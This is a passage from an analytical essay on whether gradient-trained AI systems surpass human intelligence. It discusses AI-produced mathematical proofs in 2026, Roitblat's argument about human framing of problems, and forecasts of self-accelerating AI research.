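An earlier attempt roughly shows what Claude could do without such a partner. In August 2026 Anthropic asked a research version of the model to resolve the hypothesis. It failed, but proved that a larger share of the zeros lie on the line than anyone had shown before. According to TechSpot, the human input was mostly encouragement, such as telling the model to "believe in itself". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

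The model made an original advance with very little direction in August and produced a complete proof with expert direction in November. Alpöge's direction may explain the difference, but not necessarily all of it. Anthropic's models may have improved in between, and Alpöge's timeline starts with a result from OpenAI's October release. Two companies also proved Valiant's conjecture on the same day, which makes it less likely that progress depends on one gifted guide.

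On balance, these results came mostly from the trained networks. Gradient descent set all of their weights, although people chose the architecture and wrote much of the training text. The loose reading of the claim, which allows software such as Lean alongside the network, therefore has strong support in mathematics. The Riemann proof is not part of that support, because it also had an expert human partner. The clearest example for the strict reading, in which the network works alone with its chain of thought, is still next-token prediction, where small networks surpassed people years ago.

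### Do people still do the real problem-solving?

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, would object to this way of dividing the credit between people and machines. On this view, most of solving a problem is giving it a structure, which consists of a way to describe the possible states, a set of allowed moves and a test for success. People supply all three, and the machine only does the remaining calculation. Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, from the training data and the number of layers to the prompt, and only one that the machine contributes, which is adjusting parameters by gradient descent. Roitblat calls the difference "anthropogenic debt" and compares the machine to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the finish line and walks across it.

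Counting the steps that gradient-based learning handles is a poor way to measure how much it contributes. Choosing the number of layers is one decision, whereas adjusting the parameters sets hundreds of billions of numbers that encode what the network can do. The same method would also give people too little credit. A student would be credited only with "adjusting connections between neurons", because evolution designed the brain, parents and teachers chose the lessons, and earlier mathematicians posed the problems.

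Roitblat made a more precise argument, that current models could report an insight if people had published it but could not solve an insight problem that has no known answer. An example of an insight problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. A computer could try every arrangement, but a person may notice that each domino covers one black square and one white one, and that the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. The same reasoning works for boards of any size.

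That prediction has failed. The Unique Games proof contains a construction that was new to a specialist who had spent years on the problem, and Maynard saw a new idea in the August result. Roitblat also argued that passing a test does not show how a system passed it, because it may have memorised the answers. Memorisation cannot explain these cases, because there was no existing proof to memorise.

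The point about framing still holds. People posed all the famous problems that AI systems solved in 2026, usually so exactly that a program could check a solution. Khot's conjecture was itself a major contribution that reorganised its field, and no model has yet posed a question that did so. A model can choose smaller goals for itself, as Claude did in August when it turned from the Riemann hypothesis to the share of zeros on the critical line. But many jobs consist largely of working out what the problem is. Roitblat gives the example of Venice, where somebody had to decide whether to raise the city, build flood barriers or cut carbon emissions before anyone could calculate anything. The failures in AI research occurred in this less structured kind of work.

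### Inventing a successor to gradient descent

Gradient descent might also lead to superhuman intelligence indirectly. If it can produce a good enough AI researcher, that researcher might invent a better method, such as one that learns from few examples or never stops learning. The trained system would then need to surpass people only at AI research. This could happen even if critics are right that gradient descent itself will always learn too slowly.

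This claim is weaker than the original. Evolution produced people, who built aeroplanes, but we would not say that evolution designed the jet engine. If a successor surpasses human intelligence, we should credit the successor with the ability and gradient descent with helping to find it. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to know whether to expect such machines.

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports the Anthropic figures they cite. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August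 2026.

If AI did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, so most of the speedup would come as the last tasks were automated. Genewein and colleagues explain why the speedup might then reinforce itself. If the first doubling of research speed took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into two years. They expect shortages and delays to end such growth long before that, but nobody knows when.

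They also note that algorithms have improved mainly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Models that choose experiments well could speed up that kind of progress now. Replacing gradient descent would take something closer to a breakthrough. The best available evidence that models could not yet do this is Epoch AI's test, which required much less. That evidence may soon be outdated, since the test did not include the strongest models of December 2026.

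### Which readings the record meets

By December 2026, gradient-trained systems had surpassed the human level in the narrow sense, first in Go and later in proving theorems, which many people had thought required the highest human intelligence. They had probably also done so in diagnosing simulated patients and choosing AI experiments, though the evidence for each comes from a single study.

The broad reading against individuals requires a single copy of a model to match or beat an expert in nearly every field, including those where the expert must decide what the problem is. The models that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested do not meet this standard, because they failed at open-ended research. Nobody has shown that newer models meet it.

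AI systems have also not met the broad reading against groups, because it covers the same wide range of tasks. Within mathematics, however, they have come close to its standard. In 2010 Kalai organised an open online collaboration, one of a series called Polymath, to attack the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The group was far smaller than twenty thousand experts working for ten years, but it was a real group with the technology of 2010, and it did not settle the question. The conjecture remained open until an AI model disproved it 16 years later.
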